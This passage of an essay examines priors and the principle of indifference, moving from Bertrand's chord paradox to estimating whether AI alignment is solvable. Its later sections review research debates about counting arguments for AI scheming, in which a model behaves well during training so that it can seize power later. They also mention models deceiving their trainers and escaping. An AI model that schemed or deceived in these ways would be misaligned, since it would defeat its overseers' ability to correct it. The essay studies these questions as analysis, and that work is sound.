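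Every chord except a diameter has its own midpoint, so we can look for the distribution of midpoints. Since the direction the observer faces makes no difference, the density of midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the centre.

To use the circle's size, let F(x) be the probability that the midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius. Now draw a smaller circle with the same centre, whose radius is a fraction a of the original. A straw that crosses both circles makes two chords with the same midpoint. Among the straws that cross the smaller circle, the share with midpoints within a fraction x of its radius is F(ax)/F(a). If size makes no difference, this must equal F(x):

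F(ax) = F(a) × F(x), and therefore F(x) = x^q for some positive number q

A chord is longer than the triangle's side if its midpoint lies within half the radius of the centre, so the probability of a long chord must be (1/2)^q. Choosing the midpoint at random within the circle corresponds to q = 2 and gives 1/4. Choosing a point at random along a radius corresponds to q = 1 and gives 1/2. Choosing two random endpoints gives a distribution of a different form, so it fails the test. If thrown straws produced that distribution on one circle, 1/3 of its chords would be long, but about 48% would be long on a circle with half the radius.

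We can find q by requiring that probabilities stay the same when the circle moves slightly. Each straw has a direction and a distance r from the circle's centre. The probability of a narrow bundle of straws is proportional to r^(q − 1) times the bundle's widths in distance and direction. If we slide the circle a little while the straws stay where they are, r changes but the two widths don't. The bundle keeps the same probability only if r^(q − 1) is constant, so q must be 1 and the answer is 1/2.

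Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by throwing broom straws at a circle five inches across. The chord lengths from 128 successful throws closely matched the prediction. Jaynes thought this match was to be expected, because any other distribution would differ between neighbouring circles, and a person who can't reliably hit a circle with a straw can't throw precisely enough to produce such differences.

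### Who chose the straws?

Jaynes assumed that imagining straws does "no violence to the problem". Shackel objects that it does, because Bertrand asked about a random chord without saying how to produce it. In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) strengthens the objection by deriving all three of Bertrand's answers from the symmetries that Jaynes used.

Suppose we throw a dart at the circle and draw the chord whose midpoint is where the dart lands. If we slide the circle, the dart stays where it is, whereas with a straw the midpoint moves. The probability that the dart lands in a small patch is proportional to r^(q − 2) times the patch's area. Sliding the circle changes r but not the area, so the probability stays the same only if q is 2, which makes the answer 1/4.

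To get 1/3, Drory has a person start at the centre and spin a needle to choose a point on the circumference, then spin it again at that point to choose the direction of the chord. Nothing determines which way the person faces before each spin, so all angles must be equally likely. The circle's size doesn't affect the angles, and neither does its position, because the person has to find the centre before starting.

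Drory also tested a procedure that produces chords as directly as throwing straws does. He balanced a pointed stick upright at a random point on the circumference and let it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords (34%) were longer than the triangle's side, close to the 1/3 derived from the symmetry argument for this procedure. An experiment can confirm the distribution for a given procedure, but it can't show that Bertrand's question was about that procedure.

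Even the straws give 1/2, the value that indifference predicts, only in a limit that no experiment can reach. *Experimental tests of Bertrand's question and the Duhem-Quine problem* (Liu and Adams, 2018) reports that when straws were thrown at circles, the answer depended on the circle's diameter relative to the straw's length.

Drory concludes that symmetry is a good way to calculate a distribution once we know the procedure, but that we can't use it to choose the procedure. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) similarly defends the principle of indifference, provided that the question is unambiguous and we apply the principle at the step where chance operates. In *The Principles of Probability*, Swanson (2025) argues that we can't state the principle rigorously in ordinary probability theory. He builds a formal logic in which we can, and includes Bertrand's paradox among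 its examples.

### Difficulty without a natural unit

The same reasoning about scale applies to D, the effort that alignment would take. Suppose one person measures D in researcher-years and another in researcher-months. If neither has any idea of its size, they know equally little about their numbers, so Jaynes's requirement gives them the same prior. Jaynes used this argument for two observers who time the same random events with clocks that run at different speeds.

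Let f be the density that both use. If the second unit is smaller by a factor a, a difficulty of y in the new units is y/a in the old ones. The change-of-variables rule then requires:

f(y) = f(y/a) × 1/a

Setting y equal to a gives f(a) = f(1)/a. This must hold for every a, so the density is proportional to 1/D. Symmetry therefore leads to the log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling of D the same probability.

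However, there are infinitely many doublings above one researcher-year and infinitely many below it, so if each has the same positive weight, the total is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper. Taken literally, it makes a difficulty of one to two researcher-seconds as likely as one of one trillion to two trillion researcher-years, and we already know enough about alignment to reject that.

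Jaynes accepted that complete ignorance of scale is an idealisation. A change from the size of an atom to the size of a galaxy doesn't leave any practical problem the same, so we always know something about scale. His solution was to use the 1/D density only within the range where we really are ignorant. If D lies between L and U, the chance that a budget B is enough is:

P(D ≤ B) = log(B/L)/log(U/L)

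The result depends heavily on L and U. With a budget of 100 researcher-years, these illustrative bounds give the following chances of success:

| Lower bound (researcher-years) | Upper bound (researcher-years) | Sum | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 2/4 | 50% |
| 1 | 10⁸ | 2/8 | 25% |
| 10 | 10⁴ | 1/3 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 10⁴ | 4/6 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 10⁸ | 4/10 | 40% |

An upper bound of 10⁴ researcher-years rules out any problem that would occupy a thousand researchers for more than a decade. An upper bound of 10⁸ allows for a million researchers working for a century. Someone who knows little about alignment has no obvious reason to prefer either bound, yet choosing the larger one halves the chance of success. The chance falls towards zero if we keep raising the upper bound, and rises towards one if we keep lowering the lower bound.

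### Why this symmetry and not another?

Bounds also weaken the argument from units. A uniform prior from 1 to 10,000 researcher-years is still uniform when we express it as 12 to 120,000 researcher-months, and the chance of success stays at about 1%. The log-uniform prior also keeps its form when we convert its bounds, so the change of units doesn't favour either prior. To favour the log-uniform prior, we also have to assume that we are ignorant of D's order of magnitude within the bounds, which a supporter of the uniform prior may deny.

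Another symmetry would give a uniform prior. We can count effort from the start of the field or from today, which shifts D by a constant. If the shift doesn't change what we know about D, its density must be the same everywhere. No density can have both symmetries, because this one requires it to be constant and the earlier one requires it to fall as 1/D.

Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, had recommended the 1/D form for any quantity known to be positive. Jaynes thought the quantity also had to be a scale parameter, which stretches or shrinks the whole distribution of what we observe, as the typical size of an error does for a set of measurements. A location parameter, which moves the whole distribution without stretching it, gets a uniform prior. Without a model of what we would observe at each level of difficulty, D is neither a scale parameter nor a location parameter.

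Physicists have the same trouble with quantities they understand much better. *Bayesian evidence for the tensor-to-scalar ratio r and neutrino masses mν* (Hergt, Handley and colleagues, 2021) shows how the choice of prior affects conclusions about r, which measures how much of the unevenness of the early universe took the form of gravitational waves. The data give only an upper limit on r. With a uniform prior, the odds are about 20 to 1 in favor of the standard model, which sets r to zero, over a model that allows such waves. With a logarithmic prior, the two models are about equally likely.

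The same researchers found that changing the lower bound of the logarithmic prior did not affect the odds between the two models, because all very small values of r fit the data equally well. But it did change the value of r below which 95% of the probability lies. The chance that D is below 100 also measures how much of the probability lies below a given point, so it changes with the bounds too.

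### The Jeffreys prior

In 1946 Jeffreys published a general rule that derives a prior from a statistical model, so we don't have to look for symmetries. The model gives the probability p(x|θ) of each possible observation x for every value of an unknown quantity θ (theta). The rule uses the model's Fisher information, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher:

I(θ) = the average of (d log p(x|θ)/dθ)²

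The average covers all observations the model allows, weighted by their probabilities when θ is the true value. Fisher information is high where a small change in θ greatly changes what we should expect to observe, which makes neighbouring values easy to distinguish using data. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, √I(θ).

To see why the scale makes no difference, suppose we describe the same quantity by φ (phi) instead of θ. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the derivative inside the brackets by dθ/dφ, and squaring gives:

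I(φ) = I(θ) × (dθ/dφ)², and therefore √I(φ) = √I(θ) × |dθ/dφ|

This is how a density must change when we switch scales, so we get the same prior for φ whether we calculate it directly or convert it from the prior for θ.

For example, suppose that each method researchers try has the same unknown chance θ of working. A success has probability θ, and the derivative of log θ is 1/θ. A failure has probability 1 − θ, and the derivative of its logarithm is −1/(1 − θ). The Fisher information of one trial is therefore:

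I(θ) = θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)² = 1/θ + 1/(1 − θ) = 1/(θ(1 − θ))

The Jeffreys prior for a success rate θ is the Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which is proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). It puts more weight near 0 and 1, where neighbouring values are easier to tell apart from data. It gives success rates below 10% a probability of about 20% and those between 45% and 55% about 6%, whereas a uniform prior gives each range 10%.

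The Jeffreys prior gives a probability of 1/3 that θ is at most 1/4. θ is at most 1/4 exactly when θ², the chance that two methods in a row succeed, is at most 1/16, and the Jeffreys prior for θ² also gives this a probability of 1/3. A uniform prior over θ would give 1/4, while a uniform prior over θ² would give 1/16.

### Three priors for a success rate

Before Jeffreys, Bayes and Laplace had used a uniform prior for an unknown success rate. Suppose that r of n trials have succeeded. The probability of this record is proportional to θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r), and to find the chance that the next trial succeeds we average θ over its possible values, weighted by this expression:

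P(next succeeds) = ∫θ^(r + 1)(1 − θ)^(n − r) dθ / ∫θ^r(1 − θ)^(n − r) dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. For whole numbers a and b, the integral of θ^a(1 − θ)^b is a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, where a! means 1 × 2 × … × a. Most of the factors cancel, leaving Laplace's rule of succession:

P(next succeeds) = (r + 1)/(n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The Jeffreys prior adds half of each, so after r successes in n trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (r + 1/2)/(n + 1).

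The Haldane prior, named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)). It adds nothing to the observed counts, so the chance of success equals the observed frequency r/n. Jaynes derived it from a symmetry. He imagined a large population whose members hold very different beliefs about θ and all receive the same new evidence, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the population is totally confused, the number of people who hold each belief should be the same afterwards. Multiplying odds by a factor shifts their logarithm by a constant, so only a uniform distribution over the log odds stays the same. Converted to θ, this distribution is the Haldane prior.

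| Prior | Next succeeds after 1 success in 1 trial | After 3 successes in 10 trials | After 0 successes in 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2/3 | 4/12 ≈ 33% | 1/12 ≈ 8% |
| Jeffreys | 3/4 | 3.5/11 ≈ 32% | 0.5/11 ≈ 5% |
| Haldane | 1 | 3/10 = 30% | 0 |

The Haldane prior is improper, and its posterior is proper only after at least one success and one failure. The 1 and 0 in its row are the limits as the fractions of a success and a failure that we add to the data shrink to zero.

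Jaynes saw some merit in these extreme answers. Suppose a chemist finds an unlabelled jar and sees a small sample of its contents dissolve in water. The chemist sensibly concludes that the rest will dissolve too, because samples of one compound behave alike, but Laplace's rule gives a probability of only 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve. But alignment methods can differ greatly, so one failure is a poor reason to be certain that every other method will fail.

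Jaynes reserved the Haldane prior for people who don't know whether success and failure are both possible. Observing one success and one failure turns it into the uniform prior, which therefore suits someone who knows that both can happen. Nobody knows this about methods that would fully solve alignment, because knowing that success is possible would require a working method.

We can use the three priors to calculate the chance that at least one of several untried methods works:

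| Prior | 1 method | 10 methods | 100 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 82% | 94% |
| Haldane (limit) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The uniform prior gives a 10/11 chance that at least one of ten methods works, the same as treating each number of working methods from zero to ten as equally likely. The rule of succession also explains why the tenth method had a 1/11 chance of working after nine failures, since (0 + 1)/(9 + 2) = 1/11.

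In the limit, the Haldane prior gives half the probability to "all methods work" and half to "none work", so the chance that at least one works is one half however many methods we list. But that chance falls to zero once a single method fails, and researchers have already seen methods fail.

With the uniform and Jeffreys priors, the chance that at least one method works approaches 100% as the number of methods grows. Both priors assign zero probability to θ = 0, so if the supply of methods is unlimited, no number of failures can make it at all likely that every method fails. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) discusses this weakness of Laplace's rule as the confirmation problem. Someone who takes "unsolvable" seriously has to give it its own probability before spreading the rest over θ, and none of the three priors determines how large that probability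 should be.

### The prior depends on when we plan to stop

The Jeffreys prior also depends on the plan for collecting data. Suppose each method works with probability θ, and one laboratory plans to test exactly ten methods while another plans to keep testing until one works. In both laboratories, the first nine methods fail and the tenth works. The probability of this sequence is θ(1 − θ)⁹ under either plan, so the results seem to be equally good evidence about θ.

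For the fixed number of tests, which statisticians call binomial sampling, the Fisher information is ten times that of one trial. The factor of ten doesn't affect the shape of the prior, which remains Beta(1/2, 1/2). For the other plan, negative binomial sampling, the expected number of tests is 1/θ, so the information is:

I(θ) = 1/θ × 1/(θ(1 − θ)) = 1/(θ²(1 − θ))

The prior is now proportional to 1/(θ√(1 − θ)), which puts much more weight on low success rates. The two laboratories had different plans for a situation that never arose, and for that reason alone the first gives the next method a 1.5/11 ≈ 14% chance of success and the second gives it 1/10.5 ≈ 10%.

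A defender could say that the Jeffreys prior expresses ignorance relative to a particular experiment and isn't meant to describe what a person believes about θ. That makes its dependence on the experiment less strange, but it also means a newcomer can't use the prior to decide what to believe before anyone has designed an experiment.

Stopping at the first success is the more natural plan for alignment, since one working method is enough. Under this plan the Jeffreys prior is improper because its weight near θ = 0 is infinite, and updating on any number of failures leaves it improper. It gives a usable probability only after the first success, when we already know that alignment is solvable.

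### The number of categories matters again

The Jeffreys prior stays the same when we stretch or squeeze a scale, but not when we split a category. Suppose that we could sort many comparable research problems into Olah's five levels of difficulty, and let θ₁ to θ₅ be the unknown shares at each level. The Jeffreys prior for these shares is proportional to:

1/√(θ₁ × θ₂ × θ₃ × θ₄ × θ₅)

This is a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to more than two categories, with 1/2 for each category. It treats all five levels alike, so the expected share of each is 1/5. If alignment is a random member of this group, it has a 4/5 chance of being at one of the four solvable levels. If we sort the same problems only into "solvable" and "unsolvable", the prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2) and the chance is 1/2. Martin's ten levels give 9/10. We got the same numbers by giving every cell equal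 probability.

Evidence would reduce the difference. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary problem to each category, so if s of n observed problems were solvable, the five-level version gives a probability of (s + 2)/(n + 2.5) and the two-category version gives (s + 0.5)/(n + 1). After one problem that proved unsolvable, the probabilities are 57% and 25%. After 100 problems, 60 of them solvable, both are about 60%.

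### One question and no trials

Counting successes and failures requires comparable problems, but there is only one alignment problem. We could call θ the chance that alignment is solvable and treat whether it is solvable as a single trial. The uniform and Jeffreys priors then give success a probability of 1/2, as the Haldane prior does in the limit, but only because all three treat success and failure alike. Nobody can repeat the trial, so θ is just the probability we were trying to choose.

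Difficulty raises the same issue. Suppose the effort needed to solve problems like alignment follows an exponential distribution with unknown average m. The Fisher information about m is then 1/m², so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/m, the form that Jaynes derived from a change of units. This prior describes the average effort for a series of problems. To apply it to alignment, we have to decide that alignment belongs to the series, accept the exponential model and choose bounds for m.

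Jaynes admitted that "complete initial ignorance" is too vague to determine a prior. We also have to say which changes would leave us with an equivalent problem. Physicists can often identify these changes because the laws that govern an experiment don't depend on where it takes place or which units they use. For alignment, someone would have to explain why multiplying the effort by ten gives an equivalent problem, while adding a thousand researcher-years does not.

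## Is one way of dividing the outcomes better than the others?

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, argues that some ways of dividing the outcomes are better than others. His example is the probability that a playing card in a stranger's pocket is the four of clubs. A pack has 52 cards, so treating them as equally likely gives 1/52. We could instead divide the outcomes into a three, a four or something else, which gives a four a probability of 1/3. A four is either a club or not, so the four of clubs gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Both divisions are partitions, but 1/52 is clearly the right answer and the division behind 1/6 looks contrived.

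If a general rule picked out the natural list of outcomes, the principle of indifference could give one answer instead of many. Huemer thinks we need such a rule because the probability of a conclusion, given some evidence, depends on the prior. If no prior is better than any other, he argues, no amount of evidence can make any conclusion likely.

### Starting from what explains the rest

Huemer's rule is to apply indifference to the facts that explain the others. Causes explain their effects, earlier events explain later ones, and the parts of a thing explain the whole.

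Suppose someone drew a marble from a bag that held only red, blue or green marbles, then made sure a lamp was on if the marble was red and off if it wasn't. A person who starts with the two states of the lamp gives "on" a probability of 1/2, while one who starts with the three colours gives it 1/3. Huemer's answer is 1/3, because the colour of the marble explains the state of the lamp.

The rule also works for some continuous quantities. Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours, so her average speed was between 50 and 100 miles per hour. A uniform prior over the time gives a probability of 1/2 that the drive took at most an hour and a half. The drive took at most that long if she averaged at least 66.7 miles per hour, so a uniform prior over speed gives (100 − 66.7)/(100 − 50) ≈ 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long the drive took.

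The cube factory is a harder case, and the philosopher Robert Smithson says in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that it isn't obvious how Huemer's rule would apply to it. A cube's edge length doesn't cause its volume, since the cube gets both at once. But we could look at how the factory makes the cubes. If a worker sets a saw to a certain length, the length explains the volume, and the probability of an edge of at most 1 cm is 1/2. If the worker pours a measured amount of molten iron into an adjustable mould, the volume explains the length, and the probability is 1/8. Van Fraassen's puzzle doesn't include this information, so we can use the rule to work out what we need to learn about the factory, but not to choose a probability before we learn it. Huemer accepts that the probability may be indeterminate in some cases.

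### Dividing the basic level

Even when we know which facts are basic, we still have to divide them into cells. Huemer runs into this problem with repeated trials. He assumes that the results are explained by an objective chance of success, which is the same in each trial, and gives that chance a uniform prior. This leads back to Laplace's rule of succession, which gives zero probability to a law that makes every trial fail.

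He therefore considers giving half the probability to deterministic laws, divided equally between "always succeeds" and "always fails", and spreading the other half evenly over the possible chances. If we treat alignment methods as trials of this kind, "every method must fail" starts with a probability of 1/4. After one failure it rises to:

(1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

Huemer then suggests that there might be three basic alternatives instead of two: deterministic laws, laws of chance, and no laws at all, which might make each result a matter of fifty-fifty. With a third of the probability for each, "every method must fail" starts at 1/6, and after one failure it is:

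(1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 1/3

After the same failed method, the probability that every method must fail is therefore either 1/2 or 1/3, depending on how many kinds of law are on the list.

Smithson uses the same weakness to attack Huemer's defence of learning from experience. He adds to the list of laws one in which the chance of success has been stable so far but drops to zero from now on. A long run of successes fits this law exactly as well as a law with a permanently stable chance. If the two start out equally likely, they stay equally likely, and the probability that the next trial succeeds ends up near 1/2 however many have succeeded. Someone could make a similar list for alignment, where one possibility is that methods keep working as models become more capable and another is that they work until models overtake people and then fail. Many researchers take the second possibility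 seriously for other reasons, but adding it to a list isn't a reason to give it half the probability.

The answer can even depend on a dispute about the nature of laws. Huemer's prior is uniform over the chance of working that the four methods share, and it gives the earlier figure of 4/5 for at least one success. Some philosophers, following David Hume, think that laws and chances only summarise what happens. Huemer says that on their view the individual results are more basic, so we should give every sequence of results the same probability, as Keynes did with the balls in the urn. The figure then becomes 15/16. It would be odd if a funder had to settle this dispute before estimating the chance that alignment is solvable.

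### What would explain solvability?

The solvability of alignment is more like the state of the lamp than the colour of the marble, because it depends on other facts, such as how training shapes a network, how behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations, and how well people can check work they couldn't do themselves. Under Huemer's rule, we should spread our credence evenly over the possible answers to these questions, then add up the credence in the answers that make alignment solvable.

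To do this for the lamp, we need to know which colours are possible and which of them turns the lamp on. For alignment, we have no complete list of the possible facts about learning, and we often don't know which of them would make alignment solvable. Suppose a trained network faces a new situation. It might follow the simplest rule that fits its training, the rule closest to what people do in similar situations, or a rule that depends on whether anyone is watching. If alignment were solvable in the first two cases and not in the third, equal weights would give a 2/3 probability that it is solvable. But these cases have explanations too, including the network's design, its training data and the order in which it learned things. Huemer advises using the most basic level we know of and revising our credences when we discover a deeper one, as chemists had to do when they learned that atoms have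 parts. Anyone who follows this advice for alignment should expect to revise their credences often.

Developers also choose many of the facts that explain how a network behaves. The person with the bag drew one marble, but developers can keep changing the data, the training procedure and the network until something works. Alignment is solvable in principle if at least one of their possible choices would work, so it could be solvable even if only a tiny share of those choices would.

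The principle of indifference doesn't apply where researchers know something about learning. They know, for example, that networks usually perform well on new examples similar to those in their training. Huemer's rule is still useful as advice about where to look for evidence, because we can learn more about alignment from how networks generalise than from the wording of "solvable".

### Weighting by simplicity

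Another way to choose among priors is to give simpler hypotheses more probability. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 keeps every theory that fits the observations, as Epicurus recommended, but gives simpler theories more weight, drawing on William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

To measure simplicity, he used computer programs. Imagine feeding a computer a program made of random bits, each a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. A particular program of L bits then comes up with probability 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its probability. The prior for a sequence of observations x is the chance that a random program produces it:

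P(x) = the sum of 2^(−L) over all programs that output x

The shortest programs contribute most. The length of the shortest one is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), and P(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

There is a good argument for some preference of this kind. At most 1,000 programs can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, or the total would exceed 1. A similar limit holds for any other threshold, so with infinitely many programs, nearly all the long ones must be very unlikely. But this doesn't determine how to rank the shorter ones. We could make the first trillion programs more likely as they get longer, provided the probabilities eventually fall.

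The lengths also depend on the programming language. Suppose a translator of c bits lets a computer that uses language A run programs written in language B. Any program in B then becomes a program in A with c extra bits, so:

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

A translator in the other direction gives the opposite limit, so the shortest descriptions of x in the two languages can differ in length by at most a constant, however complicated x is. With enough observations to tell the hypotheses apart, this constant stops mattering.

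For a prior, however, the constant can be enormous. Suppose two hypotheses each take 50 bits in language B, which makes them equally likely. Suppose also that the translators between languages A and B take ten bits in each direction. In language A, each hypothesis could then take from 40 to 60 bits. If one took 40 and the other 60, the odds between them would be 2^20, or about a million to one, and another language could reverse those odds. Translators between ordinary programming languages are usually far longer than ten bits.

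*Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* applies this to AI. It describes two hypothetical languages, one built around Yudkowsky's ideas about misaligned AI and the other around Bostrom's comparison of AI development to risky surgery. A future in which an AI deceives the people training it has a short description in the first language but might need a long one in the second. Which futures are simple can therefore depend on the language, although the length of the instructions for translating between the languages limits how far the resulting probabilities can differ.

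We could try to apply simplicity directly to "solvable" and "unsolvable". In English, "unsolvable" is "solvable" with a "not" attached. If the "not" added one bit to the description, "solvable" would be twice as likely as "unsolvable", with a probability of 2/3. In a language whose basic word meant "unsolvable", "solvable" would need the "not" instead, and its probability would be 1/3.

Solomonoff's prior, though, assigns weights to programs that produce observations, not to single words. To use it here, we would have to add up the weights of all the programs that describe a world in which alignment is solvable. No computer can calculate these weights exactly, because no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. Even if we knew the weights, we would still need to know in which worlds alignment is solvable, which is the question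 we started with.

### Counting the goals a model could have

AI researchers have also disagreed about how to divide the possibilities for scheming, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) puts the probability at about 25% that a model would scheme if developers used standard methods to train it on long, varied, real-world tasks and it became a somewhat better-than-human planner that understood its own situation.

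A counting argument concludes that an outcome is likely because it can happen in more ways than the alternatives. Carlsmith describes one for scheming. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, such as collecting coins, getting the reward itself, or something that nearly always goes with coins. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as producing paperclips, staples or happiness, because collecting coins now would help it survive training and pursue that goal later. More possible schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn high rewards. The strict version of the argument concludes that, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

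Carlsmith doesn't trust the strict version because it treats every possible model as equally likely to emerge from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its performance. SGD may instead favour one kind of model over another. In his analogy, a man called Bob lives in an area with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If these were the only two kinds, weighting each restaurant equally would give a probability of 10/11 that Bob ate Chinese food, and weighting each cuisine equally would give 1/2. But if Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants may hardly matter.

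The same choice arises with models. Carlsmith sorts models that get high rewards into four classes: those that want what the training rewards, those that want something closely related to it, those that want the reward itself, and schemers. Giving each class equal weight would make the probability of a schemer 1/4. This matches his overall estimate, though he doesn't derive it this way. Giving each individual goal equal weight would make a schemer almost certain if schemers' goals vastly outnumber the rest.

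He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large count. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of SGD can halve the remaining possibilities. One hundred steps would be enough to offset that ratio, and training a very large model might take more than a million. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the creationist claim that evolution couldn't have produced working proteins because almost all possible proteins are useless. That claim ignores natural selection, which is not a random draw from all possible proteins.

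Carlsmith is instead persuaded by a looser version, which he calls the hazy counting argument. Many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid schemers, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this is "unprincipled and informal". The count only makes scheming a more serious possibility than some very specific motive, such as a model's wish to get its developers a raise, and doesn't determine a probability.

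### The same argument about overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies with a parody of the strict argument. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. To generalise, a network must follow fairly specific rules, while an overfitted network can do almost anything with examples it hasn't seen. By the strict argument's logic, training should therefore nearly always produce overfitted networks, but it doesn't.

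Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to each pair. The network was trained on 992 pairs, and about 2.75 × 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all of those pairs right. An assignment picked at random from these would have roughly a 1 in 10^185,000,000 chance of being right on more than half of the other pairs. Yet real networks trained on this problem generalise to new sums.

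Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad assignments. The researchers rewarded bad performance on examples outside the training set, which produced networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training did not produce such networks, even though many were close by. In one experiment, it reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples.

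Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. It seems to work for dice, they argue, only because people make dice to land equally often on each side. If we applied it to the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to often end up balanced on a corner. They also consider Huemer's restricted version, under which the argument about scheming could hold even if the one about overfitting fails. If a model had a separate "goal slot" that explained everything it did, we could apply the principle to the goals that might fill the slot, but not to the resulting behaviour. They reply that goals are usually just patterns in behaviour, and that a network with a general-purpose planner and a replaceable goal would be inefficient to train. They put the probability of scheming arising without anyone intending it at perhaps 0.1% or less.

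The parody is a strong objection to treating every possible network as equally likely. It doesn't by itself support 0.1%, since rejecting one reason to expect schemers isn't evidence that training avoids them. To support that figure, Belrose and Pope rely on claims about what SGD favours. They say, for example, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on seeing a subtle sign that it could escape. These claims are about what explains models' behaviour, and researchers can test them.

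### Was it reasonable to expect overfitting?

Carlsmith replied that substantial credence in overfitting would have been reasonable before anyone had seen how networks behave. In a new version of his analogy, Bob's city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican restaurants and one Indian restaurant, as well as 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week, we would have been wrong to bet on the cinema, but that shouldn't make us confident that he avoided Chinese restaurants. Someone who spreads their credence over many possibilities will often give substantial credence to some that turn out false.

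Golf would be relevant if it revealed a preference that also affected where Bob ate. Similarly, the success of ordinary networks would count against scheming if whatever makes SGD avoid overfitting also made it avoid schemers. Carlsmith asks what that property could be. A bias toward models that act on the same rule in training and afterwards wouldn't be enough, because a schemer pursues the same goal in both. A bias toward simplicity might favor schemers, since their goals can be very simple. But Carlsmith also complains that arguments about simplicity are often vague about what the word means and in what sense SGD selects for it.

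He also challenged critics of indifference to say what should replace it. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, most people would give each resident a probability of about 1/1,000. One of the essay's two writers answered that a detective should look for evidence instead, and that equal weights for residents are reasonable here because we care about individuals, since we want to convict the guilty one and spare the rest. We have no comparable purpose to guide how we divide the possible goals of an AI. This reply justifies a way of dividing the outcomes by its usefulness, but, as with Anthropic's three scenarios, being useful doesn't make the outcomes equally likely.

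### Counting networks instead of functions

Evan Hubinger objected that the parody is wrong to count functions, meaning ways of assigning outputs to inputs. Training adjusts parameters, and many settings of the parameters can produce the same function.

A commenter's example shows why this matters. Suppose a network can store one megabyte, or eight million bits. Memorising the training examples takes half of that, which leaves four million bits free to take any value, so there are 2^4,000,000 such networks. If the general rule takes only 10,000 bits (an invented figure), 7,990,000 are free, so 2^7,990,000 networks follow it. The networks that generalise now outnumber the others by a factor of 2^3,990,000. Simple rules leave more bits free, so counting networks gives them more weight, much as Solomonoff's prior does.

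This count predicts the right result for addition, but it doesn't show whether schemers or non-schemers would be more common among highly capable networks. Hubinger thinks nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to count them properly. His critics also had a fair point that we learn little from counting possibilities when some are much more likely than others. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

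Networks, unlike the difficulty of alignment, come from an actual random process. Developers usually set a network's starting parameters at random, from a distribution they choose, and then train it. This distribution has the same role as the thrown straws in Jaynes's answer to Bertrand. Researchers can repeat the process with small networks and count the results, so they don't need the principle of indifference for that training method. They would still have to show that the results also hold for much more capable networks.

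### Friendly goals and Bertrand's chord

The dispute returned in May 2026, when an essay on LessWrong compared counting arguments about AI to Bertrand's chord. Both involve a random choice without specifying how it is made. The essay also compared choosing what to count to choosing a map projection. A Mercator map makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, and describing future AI systems by their goals may similarly make some kinds of system look far more common than they are.

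A reader replied that the same problem still arises when we choose how to divide the possible minds, because almost all the ways of dividing them would give a tiny share to minds that value human happiness. To make friendly minds common, the reader argued, we would have to build a lot of specific information about people into the prior. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objections.

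The reader's point has some merit. If every plausible way of drawing Bertrand's chord had given a probability below one in a million, we could call long chords rare without choosing between them. A result that holds under many different divisions is more trustworthy than one that depends on a single division. But we also need to know which divisions are plausible, and training on text written by people gives a model the kind of specific information about people that the reader had in mind.

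The author's best example comes from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, perhaps only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Many intelligent animals have legs anyway, because evolution selects for ways of moving around.

By the end, the author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, and the reader agreed that the main task is to find out how training changes the odds. The reader illustrated this with made-up numbers: odds of 1 to 10^9999 that a random, extremely capable network would be friendly, a probability of about 20% for one created from a model trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. In this example, the initial count has almost no effect on the final figure.

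### Possible goals and possible solutions

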